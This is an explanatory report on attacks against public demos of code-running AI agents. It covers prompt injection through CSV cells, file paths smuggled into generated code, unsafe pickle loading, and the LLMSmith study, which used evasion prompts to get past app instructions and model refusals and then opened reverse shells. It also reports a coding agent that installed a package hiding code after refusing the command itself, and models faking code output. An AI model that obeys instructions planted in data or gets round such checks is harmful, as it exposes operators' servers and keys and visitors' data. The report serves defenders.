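# Security Risks of Public Demos of AI Agents That Run Code

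## What a public code-running demo is, and who might attack it

A code-executing agent is a program in which a language model writes code, software called a runtime executes it, and the model reads the result and continues. Much of the appeal is better arithmetic. Language models are poor at calculation, so recent ones turn a numerical question into a short program and have the computer run it, as Park explains in *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities*, a technical brief from the security company Trend Micro.

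A public demo is a hosted copy of a code-running agent that strangers can use over the web with little or no vetting. Its operator is the person or organisation that hosts it and pays for its servers and model calls. Anyone who uses it is a visitor, whether honest or not. Many demos sit on platforms such as Hugging Face, which turns a repository of code into a running web app called a Space. For *Your Space is My Zone*, Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026) collected 972,546 public AI apps from Hugging Face and two similar platforms, Replicate and ModelScope. That count includes every kind of AI app, not only agents that run code.

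An operator who puts up a public code-running demo agrees to run programs that strangers helped write. Most of those strangers only want something harmless, such as a chart, but the operator cannot reliably tell them from attackers.

### One honest session

*Data Analyst Agent*, a demo on Hugging Face, lets visitors upload a CSV (a plain-text table with commas between the columns) and ask questions about it. A shop owner might upload a year of sales to such a demo and ask which region grew fastest in the last quarter.

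The web page passes the file and the question to the server. There a framework, a ready-made library such as LangChain, drops the question and a short description of the table into a prompt template written in advance. The visitor never talks to the model directly, as Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*; everything goes through the framework. The model itself usually runs elsewhere, on the machines of a company such as OpenAI, which charges the call to the operator's account. Back come a few lines of Python, perhaps these:

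```python
sales = pd.read_csv("sales.csv")
q = sales.groupby(["region", "quarter"])["revenue"].sum().unstack()
print(((q["Q4"] - q["Q3"]) / q["Q3"]).sort_values())
```

The server runs the code. If the revenue column holds text such as "£1,200" where the code expects numbers, Python stops with an error, the framework adds the error message to the conversation, and the model writes a corrected version. When the code produces the figures, the framework sends them back to the model, which writes the answer that the page displays. The US standards institute NIST (2025) treats feeding results into the next prompt as the defining feature of an agent. Simpler apps, like those Liu and colleagues describe, skip this step and send the code's output straight to the visitor.

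The Python runtime that adds up revenue can also open other files on the server, start other programs and connect to other machines, unless the operator prevents it.

### The terms of art

Operators steer the model with standing instructions called the system prompt. In a direct prompt injection, an attacker types instructions that make the model depart from the system prompt. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker's instructions are inside content that the model processes, such as a web page or a spreadsheet cell. Both work because a language model receives its instructions and data together as one run of text. NIST reserves "indirect" for attacks by a third party, but a malicious visitor can also upload a file containing such instructions. It is clearer to define the term by how the instructions reach the model, regardless of who the attacker is.

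A poisoned data file is a data file whose cells, column names, metadata or format someone has crafted to make the agent or its software misbehave. It need not contain instructions at all. In June 2024 Park uploaded to ChatGPT an Excel sheet of normal data with a hyperlink attached to one cell, and the software that parses spreadsheets failed with an error that the rest of the system did not handle. (Poisoned *training* data is a different matter: it changes the model itself, long before any visitor arrives.)

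Remote code execution, or RCE, means that an outsider can run commands of their choice on someone else's machine. The operator of a demo intends it to run code only to analyze the visitor's table, so it counts as RCE when a visitor can run whatever they like. The harm depends largely on the sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files, network addresses and resources the executed code can reach. Park found that ChatGPT's data-analysis feature launches a container (a walled-off compartment of a server's operating system) when a conversation needs to run code, and blocks the container's access to the internet. Traffic leaving a sandbox is called egress, and it can carry out stolen data or fetch further attack code. A blocklist is a much weaker restriction that rejects code containing listed words or patterns and lets everything else run.

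Published flaws have a public identifier, the CVE, and a severity score from 0 to 10, the CVSS. The security company Rapid7 describes CVE-2026-41264 as a flaw in Flowise, a drag-and-drop tool for building language-model apps. Before version 3.1.0, anyone who could send prompts to an app containing Flowise's CSV agent, even without logging in, might get the model to write a script that ran the attacker's commands on the server. Liu and colleagues list a CVSS score of 9.8 for a similar flaw in LangChain's function for building CSV agents. Because a CVE describes software that many people install, whether a particular demo is open to attack also depends on which version it runs and how the system around it is set up.

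### Two attackers

Attackers of a demo come in two sorts, and a defence that stops one may do nothing about the other.

The malicious visitor opens the demo, types the prompt and chooses the file. They see the output, including error messages, and can use it to adjust the next attempt. They don't always need outbound network access to steal data, since the demo may well display a password on their screen if the code prints it. The operator is the obvious victim, but other visitors are also at risk, because an attacker who controls the server can change what it does for everybody else. Liu and colleagues showed this on an app they had set up themselves, altering its main program so that it gave honest users false answers. A similar change could record the API keys that some apps ask users to supply.

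The outsider attacks without using the demo, by planting a file, such as an open dataset or an email attachment, and waiting for an honest visitor to upload it. NIST notes that the person harmed in an indirect attack is often the system's own user, and Park's work on ChatGPT is an example. Park assumed that planted instructions had already reached the model, and had them start a background program in the sandbox. The program replaced the links in the user's Word and Excel files with links chosen by the attacker. A session can last several hours, and any document handled in that time is at risk. The sandbox had no internet access, but the attack didn't need it, because the user downloads the altered document and may well pass it on to colleagues.

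Some planted files do damage without any malicious code. *Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a file that tells the agent to multiply all revenue by 1.5. An agent with no rule about which source to believe follows the instruction and reports an inflated total, and the analyst who asked for the total has no reason to doubt it.

The outsider can also attack the operator, because code runs on the operator's server no matter who prompted it. But the outsider doesn't know which agent will open the file, or when, and can't watch an attempt fail and try again. To steal anything, they also need a way to get it out, either over an outbound network connection or through the unwitting visitor.

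Wang and colleagues make much the same distinction within companies, between an external contributor of data and a malicious or compromised employee. In most of the attacks they study, the contributor plants the data and an innocent analyst later triggers the attack by asking an ordinary question. On a public demo, anyone with a browser can take the employee's place.

### What the operator can lose

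The easiest thing for an attacker to reach is often the key to the operator's account with a model provider. Hugging Face's *Spaces Overview* tells developers to keep keys out of their source code and store them as "secrets", which most Spaces receive as environment variables, named values that a program can look up. This hides the key from people who read the source, but if the agent's Python runs inside the app, it can read the key like any other value.

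A stolen key can be expensive. Smith, in *AI Token Jacking*, cites a case from the security research group Unit 42 in which unauthorised use ran up nearly $1 million in charges before the victim contained it. Shivam (2026), reporting on a study by the security company CrowdStrike, describes nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. Neither report is specifically about demos, and a key with a low spending limit would cost its owner far less, but they show how quickly charges can build up. Keys can also leak when the demo itself has no flaw. Hugging Face disclosed in June 2024 that someone had gained unauthorised access to Spaces secrets. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) treats that incident as proof that a platform had to consider its users' credentials exposed, but not that an attacker took or used every one of them.

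Attackers may also want a demo's computing time. Hugging Face's basic hardware has no hourly charge, but machines with a graphics processor start at $0.40 an hour, and the largest listed, with eight graphics processors, costs $23.50 an hour, or $564 a day. An attacker who runs their own jobs on a rented machine gets free use of hardware the operator pays for and slows the demo for everyone else.

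The server's value to an attacker depends on where it is hosted. On a Space, the standard disk is not persistent, which limits how long an intruder's changes can last. Gu and colleagues also looked for the known ways of crossing from one app to another on the three platforms and found none. A demo on a university machine or a company's own server lacks these protections unless the operator adds them. There an attacker can install a backdoor, come back later, and try to reach machines that are accessible from the server but not from the internet. When Trail of Bits audited Gradio 5 (2024), a new version of a popular library for building demo pages, one question was whether attackers could send requests into the internal network of whoever ran the server. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an intruder used a malicious dataset to run code on one worker machine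 and then moved into several internal clusters. Underhill (2026), in *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face*, identifies the intruder as AI agents in a security test.

Other visitors' files are also at risk. Gu and colleagues found that all three platforms may serve different users of the same app from one container, and that none deletes temporary files between sessions. Unless the developer adds code to delete these files, one visitor's sales figures can still be there when the next visitor's code runs. A separate sandbox for each session would prevent this. NVIDIA recommends isolating every execution so that harmful code affects only a single session or user.

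### How a demo differs from an internal tool

The operator of a public demo usually knows nothing about its visitors, whereas a company that gives its analysts the same agent knows who they are and can dismiss them. An attacker may not need much skill. Liu and colleagues stress that the attack can consist entirely of ordinary language, while the model writes the code.

Visitors can also keep trying, so an attack that rarely works may still succeed eventually. Studies of prompt injection usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that meet the study's condition for success. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a rate of 1%, 300 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent. A hard barrier may stop every one of them, while an attacker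 who learns from error messages may need far fewer than 300. But if a demo has no limit on use, a defence that stops 99% of attempts may delay an attacker by only an afternoon.

Many operators also publish their source code. Anyone can read and clone the code of a public Hugging Face Space, so an attacker can study the prompt template, see which library executes the code and what filter protects it, and then practise on a private copy where the operator can't see failed attempts. Hugging Face's paid plans offer a "protected" setting that hides the source while keeping the app public. Liu and colleagues broke into a much larger share of the apps whose code they could read than of the closed apps, but some of that gap comes from how they picked their targets, since many of the closed apps turned out not to run code at all.

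Maintenance is the last difference, and perhaps the least visible from outside. Gu and colleagues counted 139,475 apps, about one in seven of their collection, that ran old library versions with known RCE flaws, such as old versions of Gradio. This suggests that nobody is looking after these apps, though it does not prove that an attacker can get in, and most may never have attracted one. Liu and colleagues failed to break into 34 apps, 13 of them only because the apps had stopped working properly.

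## How a question or a data file becomes running code

An attacker can get code to run on a demo's server in four ways: by asking the model for it, by planting an instruction in a data file, by planting a value that ends up inside otherwise ordinary code, or by supplying a file that runs code when the software opens it. These methods differ in who controls the input, where text turns into code, and what it would take to stop them.

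### Asking the model for harmful code

The shortest path starts in the question box, where a visitor types a request unrelated to their table, such as listing the server's files or printing its settings. The model writes the code and the server runs it, as in the Flowise flaw.

LlamaIndex's *Pandas Query Engine* guide describes a tool that answers questions about tables by running code written by a language model. The tool puts the visitor's question into a prompt that requests Python code using pandas, the standard Python library for tables. It then passes the reply to `eval()`, a Python function that runs text as code. When the question is which of three cities has the most people, the model replies `df['city'][df['population'].idxmax()]`, and `eval()` returns Tokyo. An expression that reads a private file would run on the server the same way unless the tool's filter caught it. LlamaIndex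 mentions "some level of filtering" but still advises against using the tool in production without heavy sandboxing or virtual machines.

The model may refuse to list folders or print settings, but programmers routinely do both, and the model can't tell whether the person typing owns the server. NVIDIA's *From Assistant to Adversary* advises developers to "assume prompt injection", which means designing the agent as if an attacker could decide what the model writes and so control everything that happens afterwards.

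Checking the question first is hard too. MITRE's *CWE-1427*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, gives the example of a chatbot that takes two catalogue numbers and explains the difference between the weaknesses they identify. An attacker types extra instructions after the second number. The fix is a short check that rejects anything except "CWE-" followed by digits, which works because catalogue numbers have a fixed form. A question about a sales table could be almost any sentence, so a demo has no fixed pattern to check unless the operator replaces the question box with a menu.

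LangChain requires developers to switch on an option called `allow_dangerous_code` before its table agent will start. The accompanying notice includes the warning "Do not use this code with untrusted inputs", but all inputs to a public demo are untrusted.

To break this chain, the operator has to stop running code that the model writes. *InData* (2025) describes a system in which the model picks from a fixed set of tools, such as one that returns the mean of a column. The tools can read the uploaded table but not change it, and intermediate results go into temporary files with random names. If no combination of tools answers the question, the model can call a tool that ends the attempt. Visitors are limited to what the tools can do, which removes much of the reason for having a code-running agent. The operator still has to check the arguments the model passes to the tools, because a tool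 that accepts any file name could open another visitor's file.

### Planting an instruction in the file

Here the attacker is whoever wrote the file, and the person who uploads it may be entirely honest. Suppose a visitor has downloaded this five-row CSV, in which square brackets stand in for the attacker's wording:

```text
region,revenue,notes
North,1200,
South,950,late invoice
East,1430,[a sentence asking the assistant to create an empty file called marker.txt before answering]
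West,880,
North,640,refund pending
```

The visitor asks for total revenue by region. By default, LangChain's table agent copies the first five rows of a table into the prompt. This file has only five rows, so the model receives all of it. The prompt contains a task description from the operator's software, then the five rows, including the attacker's sentence, and then the visitor's question. LlamaIndex's template puts the table preview directly before the words "Follow these instructions".

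If the model treats the note as part of its task, it might write this:

```python
open("marker.txt", "w").close()
print(df.groupby("region")["revenue"].sum())
```

The first line creates the empty file and prints nothing. The second prints the correct totals: 1,430 for East, 1,840 for North, 950 for South and 880 for West. The visitor sees these figures in a table and would find no mistake by checking them by hand. An attacker could have the first line copy a key instead of creating a marker file, and the table would still be correct.

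Some demos display the generated code, so a careful visitor might spot the extra line. But LangChain's settings for logging the agent's steps and for returning them with the answer are both off by default. LangChain's *Pandas Dataframe* shows the full trace of a harmless session, in which the model runs `df.shape[0]`, gets 891 and replies that the table has 891 rows. Someone who saw only the reply could not tell whether the code had done anything else.

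A visitor could also easily catch the note by reading a five-row file before uploading it, but is unlikely to catch it in a file with fifty thousand rows. Other formats can hide the text altogether. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) reviews attacks in which a program extracts different text from what a person sees, for example because a web page contains a hidden comment or a doctored font displays one letter in place of another.

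In a longer table, a note in the first five rows reaches the model with the preview, but a note in row 4,000 reaches it only if some code prints that text. Some agents don't use a preview. The prompt in *TopBench* (2026), a set of test questions about tables, gives the model only the column names and tells it to inspect the data by running code. But the column names also come from the file, and the model sees cell text as soon as its code prints a few rows. Error messages can also contain cell text. When Python fails to convert "£1,200" into a number, the error message includes that value.

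Keeping all text from the file away from the model that writes the code would break this chain. The framework would have to switch off the preview, replace the column names with neutral labels, and withhold printed text and error messages. The model then could not identify which column held revenue unless the visitor said so, and it could not correct code that failed.

### Why the model does not separate data from instructions

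*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres et al., 2023) gave the original account of indirect prompt injection. It described how new applications fed models text written by people other than the user, whereas earlier researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing the prompt. The paper compared processing such text to executing arbitrary code. One of its examples was Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page open in the user's browser. Instructions on that page could change the chatbot's behaviour even when the user couldn't see them.

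Confusion between data and commands is much older than language models. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) compares it to a weakness of old telephone networks, where control signals travelled on the same channel as the voice and a caller could operate the switch by whistling. A new standard removed the weakness in the 1980s by moving the signals to a separate channel. Databases had a similar problem called SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form became part of a database command. Parameterised queries solved it by having the programmer write the command with gaps and send the values separately, so the database never interprets a value as a command.

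A language model has no separate channels for instructions and data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that a model only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far. A sentence labelling the following rows as data is just more text that influences the prediction. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly concludes that delimiters, role labels and written warnings are useful but do not create a hard security boundary.

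Developers have tried to train models to give some sources of text more authority than others. They enclose each piece of text in tags that mark its source, such as the system prompt, the user or a tool. Output from a tool is supposed to inform the model but never command it. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, studied how these tags affect the model internally. They placed identical passages of web text in different tags and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. When they applied it to a real conversation with the tags removed, it still recognised the model's own reasoning by its style. The result hardly changed when they tagged the whole conversation as user text. Text written in the style of a user also registered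 mostly as user text, even when it was tagged as tool output.

This would explain why a note in a spreadsheet can work as an instruction, since it sounds like something a user would type. The classifier needs access to a model's internals, which outsiders do not have for closed models, but Ye and colleagues also used forged reasoning to attack several closed OpenAI models, with considerable success. They suspect that when models resist planted instructions, they often do so because they recognise a familiar kind of attack. If so, a polite request for an empty file might get through because it does not resemble one.

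Some frameworks also put the wrong tag on the data. When LangChain's table agent uses a model's built-in tool calling, it puts the table's first five rows in the system message, next to the operator's instructions. If the attacker's note is in those rows, a model that followed its tags perfectly would give it the same authority as the operator's instructions.

Training a model to ignore everything in a data file that reads like an instruction would not help either. A cell may contain a note that revenue is in thousands or that the analyst should leave out refunds, and the visitor will want the agent to act on it. The agent has to decide which notes belong to the analysis, and an attacker can write a note that appears to belong.

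David C thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one parameterised queries gave databases. The post calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges can trick into acting for them. In the CSV example, whoever wrote the note has no access to the server, but the agent does. The practical advice is to limit what the model can do, using ordinary software that does not depend on its judgement.

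### Planting a value that ends up in the code

A file can also change what code does without containing a request. Suppose the East row's note is now a file path that ends in `marker.txt` and points to a folder outside the visitor's session. The visitor asks for the same totals and adds that the agent should save them under the file name given in the notes. The model writes:

```python
totals = df.groupby("region")["revenue"].sum()
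totals.to_csv("[path copied from the notes column]")
print(totals)
```

The table on the page is correct again, and this time the model did exactly what the visitor asked. But the attacker chose the file's path. If that path had pointed to one of the demo's own files, the code could have overwritten it.

The value can do more damage if it contains code. Wang and colleagues list configuration values, file paths and free-text notes as places to plant Python or shell commands that the model then includes in its own program. In Python, quotation marks show where text begins and ends. If a planted value contains a quotation mark and the model copies it without neutralising it, the text ends early, and Python may read the rest of the value as code. Training a model to ignore instructions in files would not prevent this, because the file contains no instruction.

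The name of a software package can have the same effect. NVIDIA's researchers tested Cursor, a coding tool that can run commands on a developer's machine. Cursor refused to run a command in a bug report that would have downloaded and run remote code. The researchers then hid the code in a Python package and proposed adding that package to the project's list of required software. When a user told Cursor to review the proposal, it installed everything on the list to test the change, and the hidden code ran during installation.

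The remedy for smuggled code is much like the one for SQL injection. If the generated program reads the path from the table and passes it to a function as an argument, Python treats it as text, whatever characters it contains. That doesn't help with the marker file, because a path can do harm even when Python treats it as text. The operator can break both versions of the chain by providing a save function that takes the name as an argument, discards any folder in it and always writes to the session's own directory. That function must be the only way to save a file, and if the model can write any Python, only a sandbox can enforce that.

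### Supplying a file that runs code when opened

A framework has to open a file before it can show the model a preview, and with some formats, opening it is enough to run an attacker's code. The best-known example is pickle, Python's own format for saving objects. A pickle file names the functions that will rebuild the saved objects, and the loader calls them. An attacker can name any other function that Python can call, including one that runs system commands. *Pickle's nine flaws* explains that the danger comes from these calls, not from code stored in the file.

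The pandas documentation warns that `read_pickle`, which loads pickle files, can be unsafe with data from untrusted sources. In 2022 a developer reported to the project that a security scanner had flagged the function in every version. Augspurger (2022), in *Security Issue*, replied for the maintainers that it was "working as intended". No update will remove this danger, so each app's developers are responsible for not using the function on a stranger's file. OpenSSF's *CWE-502*, part of an open-source security guide, recommends pickle only where no text-based alternative exists.

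Formats that are meant to hold only data can have the same problem by accident. *CVE-2023-47248* (Pitrou, 2023) describes a flaw in PyArrow, a library that reads Parquet and Feather, two common formats for large tables. A malicious file could run code when PyArrow opened it, and Pitrou gave files from an app's users as an example of a dangerous source. The flaw affected every version from 0.14.0 to 14.0.0. Version 14.0.1 fixed it, but only for operators who update.

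The file's creator controls this attack, and the file becomes code inside the loader. The model's training and the system prompt make no difference, because the model may not have received anything yet. Sandboxing the agent's Python tool may not help either. In LangChain's own example, the app reads the table before it creates the agent, so a malicious file would run with the app's full access.

The simplest way to stop a data file from running code is to accept only CSV files and open them with a CSV parser, whatever the file name ends in. A parser can have bugs, but a CSV file has no place to name a function for it to call. The demo has to check files at upload, because if it stores any file and leaves the agent to open it, the model may see a name ending in `.pkl` and write `read_pickle` itself.

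### Formula injection and poisoned training data

Spreadsheet formula injection, also called CSV injection, targets people who use spreadsheet programs, not agents that read CSV files. MITRE's *CWE-1236* describes how an attacker enters text beginning with an equals sign into an application, which later exports it to a CSV file. When someone opens the file, Excel or a similar program treats the text as a formula, whereas pandas reads it as ordinary text. The formula may send data elsewhere or even run a command, though current versions of Excel warn the user first.

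A demo that lets visitors download their results can still pass such a formula on. The harm then happens on the visitor's computer, where the operator's sandbox has no effect. Cleaning the cells is awkward. OWASP's *CSV Injection*, a page from a web-security foundation, lists plus and minus signs, the at sign, tabs and carriage returns as risky first characters alongside the equals sign, and an attacker can also use commas and quotation marks to start a new cell in the middle of a value. Removing every leading minus sign would make negative numbers positive. MITRE suggests putting an apostrophe in front of risky cells, which works in Excel but perhaps not elsewhere.

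Poisoned training data, unlike a poisoned data file, changes the model itself, so it can affect any later session, whatever file the visitor uploads. Wang and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the attacker cannot change the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. Greshake and colleagues noted that planting instructions takes less skill and money than such attacks and requires almost no control over the model. A poisoned data file is also easier to deal with, since the operator can delete it, whereas a poisoned model needs retraining or replacement. A poisoned file can also become poisoned training data if an operator trains a model on visitors' uploads.

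## Tests of live public apps

In 2023 Liu and colleagues began testing whether a typed request was enough to take over live apps. Their study, published in final form in 2024, was the first systematic attack on deployed demos of this kind. Using a method they called LLMSmith, they searched frameworks for functions that run whatever a model writes, then attacked 51 live apps that used or appeared to use such functions. They broke into 17. They attacked the apps only through the question box, so the results don't cover poisoned data files.

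### From framework to running code

Liu and colleagues define a vulnerable interface as a function that a framework offers to app developers and that takes user input, involves a language model, and eventually executes code from either the model's reply or the user's input. The definition has no condition about sandboxes, so a function can fit it and still be fairly safe to expose. For example, Auto-GPT, an early agent program, had two routes to code execution but ran the code in a separate container, and the researchers counted no vulnerability in the version they examined.

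They found these functions by working backwards from the Python functions that execute text as code or launch other programs. They searched each framework for files that mention those Python functions and mapped which function calls which within those files. They then repeated the search for each caller until they reached a function that an app developer would use. In LangChain, one such trail, known as a call chain, leads from Python's `exec` through the agent's Python tool to the function that creates a table agent. The call chains were mostly short, averaging two to six steps in every framework.

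The 11 frameworks contained 51 call chains (coincidentally the same as the number of apps), and the researchers could use 44 of them to run arbitrary code. They counted 20 separate vulnerabilities, of which 19 allowed remote code execution and one let an attacker read and write files. A prompt alone could trigger 17 of the 20. The frameworks' developers confirmed 17 vulnerabilities, and 13 received CVEs.

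In *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues ran the scanner on 20 popular open-source agents. It found 10 real vulnerabilities and produced 332 false positives, often because users could not control what reached the dangerous function. These false positives matter little for the app results, because the LLMSmith researchers attacked each app instead of relying on the scan.

### Choosing and attacking the apps

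Liu and colleagues looked for apps with public source code by searching GitHub for six of the vulnerable functions, taken from LangChain, LlamaIndex and PandasAI (a library for asking questions about tables). The search returned 453 repositories. Developers often link to a running copy of their app in the project description, so the researchers extracted all 2,398 links. Filtering out images, social media pages and other irrelevant addresses left 157 links, 65 of which led to hosted apps. The researchers then removed apps that were broken, required an invitation or did not use a vulnerable function, which left 24.

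To find apps without public source code, the researchers searched social networks and two online directories of AI apps for keywords from the descriptions of the GitHub projects, such as "data analysis" and "csv". They found 136 candidates, but many had broken pages or required payment or a complicated registration, which left 27.

The researchers then put each app through a series of tests:

1. They asked for simple arithmetic or printed text, to check that the app worked.
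2. They asked three questions that a model could hardly answer without running code, such as the hash of a random string (a fixed-length value computed from the text). An app passed if it got at least two right.
3. They asked the app to run an ordinary system command, such as listing files.
4. If that failed, they tried again with an evasion technique. Some techniques used wording meant to override the app's instructions or the model's refusals, and others used code meant to get around the framework's limits on Python.
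5. They had the server contact a machine of their own, to see whether it allowed egress.
6. They had the server download and start a program that gave them a remote command line, known as a reverse shell.

The second test was necessary because models sometimes generate fake output for code that never ran. One app showed the researchers what appeared to be lines from a file on its server. The developer later confirmed that the app couldn't run code.

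### What they broke into

Of the 17 apps that Liu and colleagues exploited, 16 allowed RCE. The other allowed SQL injection, in which the model wrote the harmful database command. (*Prompt to SQL Injections in LLM Integrated Web Applications Risks and Defenses* reports flaws of this kind in five real-world apps.) All 16 apps that allowed RCE could also connect to outside addresses. The researchers obtained a reverse shell on 14 of them, and on four of those they gained root, the account with full administrative rights. Two of the four were already running as root, and the other two had unsafe permission settings on system programs.

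Full remote control of an app's server may give an attacker only a container that holds that one app and its keys. When the researchers filtered links, they kept addresses on known hosting services such as Streamlit's, where apps may run in such containers.

Attacks on seven of the 16 apps needed no evasion. Attacks on another seven needed wording that got past the model's instructions or refusals, and attacks on the other two needed code that got around restrictions on Python. Some of the difference comes from the prompt templates. PandasAI surrounds the visitor's question with a long description of the table and the task. Its designers intended this to improve answers, but Liu and colleagues found that it also gave some protection, because a short malicious request often got lost in the longer text.

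The 34 failures are at least as informative as the successes:

| Outcome | Apps with public source | Apps found without source | All apps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Exploited | 14 | 3 | 17 |
| Malfunctioned | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| Could not run code | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Restricted the user's prompts | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Protected code execution | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Other causes | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Total | 24 | 27 | 51 |

Attacks succeeded against 17 of the 51 apps, or 33%. Of the other 34, 13 malfunctioned and 10 could not run code. Excluding those 23 apps, attacks succeeded against 17 of 28, or 61%. Only two apps withstood attack because their developers had protected code execution, in both cases by running the code in the visitor's own browser.

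That figure may still be too low for apps that really run code. Only 20 of the 51 passed the second test, which checked for code execution. If all 16 apps with RCE were among them, as the order of the tests implies, the researchers could run their own commands on 80% of those 20. A failure also means only that this set of prompts didn't work, so a more patient attacker might have broken into some of the six apps that failed for other reasons.

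### Does publishing the source make a demo easier to attack?

Liu and colleagues exploited 58.3% of the apps with public source code and 11.1% of the others. They attribute the gap to attackers being able to read the code.

Much of the difference between the two groups comes from how the researchers picked the apps. They chose the apps with public source because the code called a function they already knew to be vulnerable. They chose the others because a description contained words like "data analysis", and nine of those 27 turned out not to run code. Without the malfunctioning and non-executing apps, the figures are 14 of 16 (88%) for the apps with public source and 3 of 12 (25%) for the others. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large, even in a sample this small. But the 12 other apps may have used different frameworks, and a commercial product listed in an app directory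 may have had more security work than a hobby project on GitHub.

The labels are also imprecise, because the researchers later found public source code for eight of the 27 apps in the second group. The comparison is really between two ways of finding apps. A fair test would give two teams the same apps and let only one team read the code.

Reading the source code surely makes it easier to get around an app's filter. It would have made little difference for the seven apps that ran system commands on request, and hiding the source of such an app does not fix the vulnerability.

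When the researchers reported the flaws to app developers, some fixed their apps within two hours, but seven reports were still unanswered at publication. Most framework developers replied within a day or two, though their fixes often took much longer.

### Harm to other visitors

Liu and colleagues used their own copy of a real app to test several ways that someone who has taken over a demo could attack its later visitors.

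They first edited the app's main program file so that the app replied "I don't know!" to visitors who asked about a CSV file. An attacker could just as easily make it return false figures or a link to a fake login page.

They also stole visitors' API keys by adding code that recorded each key as the visitor entered it and sent it to the attacker. The app kept working normally, so victims saw no sign of the theft. An attacker can capture typed questions and uploaded files in the same way. In a data-analysis demo, the uploads may be the most valuable target, since people upload sales records, survey responses and other tables they would not publish.

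In another version, visitors to the altered page saw a notice that they had to download a file containing a "secret token", a stand-in for malware, before they could use the app. Visitors' trust in the demo helps this attack move from the operator's server to their own computers.

These attacks work only if the code that the agent runs has permission to change the app's files and later visitors use the same copy of the app. The researchers didn't attempt the edits on live apps, so nobody knows how many of the 16 met both conditions. Restarting the app from a clean copy removes the malicious edit, but visitors still have to cancel any stolen keys.

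Apps can also expose visitors' data without a break-in. Gu and colleagues found 9,372 apps that wrote users' input to their logs, and any Hugging Face user could access the logs of any public app there, even though the website hid the button for viewing them. The logged input included prompts to language models in 5,755 of the apps, credentials such as OpenAI keys in 138, and personal medical data in 62. These figures come from scanning source code and having a language model sort the names and labels of the input fields, so they show what the apps were written to log, but not whether anyone stole the data.

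### Whether the results still hold

Nobody appears to have published results from repeating the LLMSmith test on live code-running demos, so the only figures of this kind are about three years old. Liu and Li reported the same results for the 51 apps in a 2024 conference talk, *LLM4Shell*, but covered only eight frameworks. They evidently added frameworks for the final paper without testing more apps.

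The LLMSmith sample was not meant to represent AI apps in general. In *TaintP2X*, He, Wang and colleagues scanned the source code of 4,772 open-source repositories for places where a model's output reaches a dangerous function. They found such paths in 75 projects, or 1.6%, and developers had confirmed seven vulnerabilities by the time of publication. Their tool missed 8 of 35 known flaws in a separate test, so the true share is probably higher, but it is unlikely to be close to a third. The two figures are compatible because most software that uses a language model does not run code the model writes. For someone planning a public data-analysis agent, the LLMSmith sample is the closer comparison, at least if the agent uses a similar framework and runs its code on the app's own server.

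The study's example of a typical model is GPT-3.5, and models have changed a great deal since then. A newer model might refuse some requests that worked in 2023. Liu, Zhang and colleagues provide a partial check from 2025, using GPT-4o. They ran 20 popular open-source agents themselves and built a program that wrote prompts, tracked how far each one got towards a dangerous function, and revised it. The program found 34 vulnerabilities in 14 of the agents. The researchers then replaced the harmless test code with harmful code to see whether the model would object, and they exploited all 34. Twenty of the exploits needed no special wording to get past the model's defences, while the other 14 did. Five needed a way around code restrictions.

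The search cost at most $6.90 in model fees per agent, but it also required the source code and some manual preparation. The experiment can't show how a current model would behave in a demo, because GPT-4o is now old too and some of the 34 flaws do not involve running code. It does show that replacing GPT-3.5 with a better model was not enough. One reason may be that developers were relying on the model to protect the server. The developers of TaskWeaver, an agent maintained by Microsoft, had instructed the model to reject requests that posed a security risk, but the researchers consider such instructions fairly easy to bypass.

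A bigger change may be where the code runs. *Running in CIRCLE* (2025) notes that developers once had to set up their own environment for running code but can now turn on a model provider's code interpreter with a single setting. In a demo built that way, any command an attacker gets it to execute runs on the provider's machines, not on the operator's server. It is not known how many public demos have switched.

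Using the provider's sandbox doesn't protect files that the operator puts inside it. *When GPT Spills the Tea* (2025) tested 450 randomly chosen custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that people configure and share, all containing files their builders had uploaded. With Code Interpreter on, 95.95% leaked those files, and with it off, none leaked them through the sandbox. Visitors had no permission to download the originals, but code in the sandbox could read them, and visitors could download any files the code created. The study counted 83,208 custom GPTs with uploaded files and Code Interpreter switched on. This live test is larger and more recent than LLMSmith's, but the attacks exposed builders' files rather than giving control of a server.

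### Larger audits of deployed apps

In the largest later audit, Gu and colleagues scanned the code of nearly a million hosted apps. They traced text from an app's input boxes to functions that execute commands, and flagged 1,442 places where a user might be able to inject code. They checked 300 of these by hand and confirmed 83. If that sample is typical, about 400 of the flagged places are real vulnerabilities. Many of the false alarms came from apps that check the input before using it.

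In the most common confirmed flaw, an app inserts a file path from the user into a system command, for example to convert an audio file, so an attacker can exploit it without manipulating a language model. Gu and colleagues excluded prompt injection, so their roughly 400 flaws don't include the kind that LLMSmith tested, and a data-analysis demo could have both. Dividing their count by the number of apps therefore wouldn't give a valid estimate of how many code-running agents are open to attack.

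All three platforms allowed apps to connect to any outside address through the standard web ports. An operator who keeps the default settings therefore leaves the app with outbound network access, which all 16 LLMSmith apps with remote code execution (RCE) also had.

The audit also found 27 apps with apparent backdoors in their own code. One had accepted commands from anyone on the internet for about a year, and during that time another user copied the app along with its backdoor. People often start a new demo by copying an existing one, so an operator can inherit a vulnerability without writing any unsafe code.

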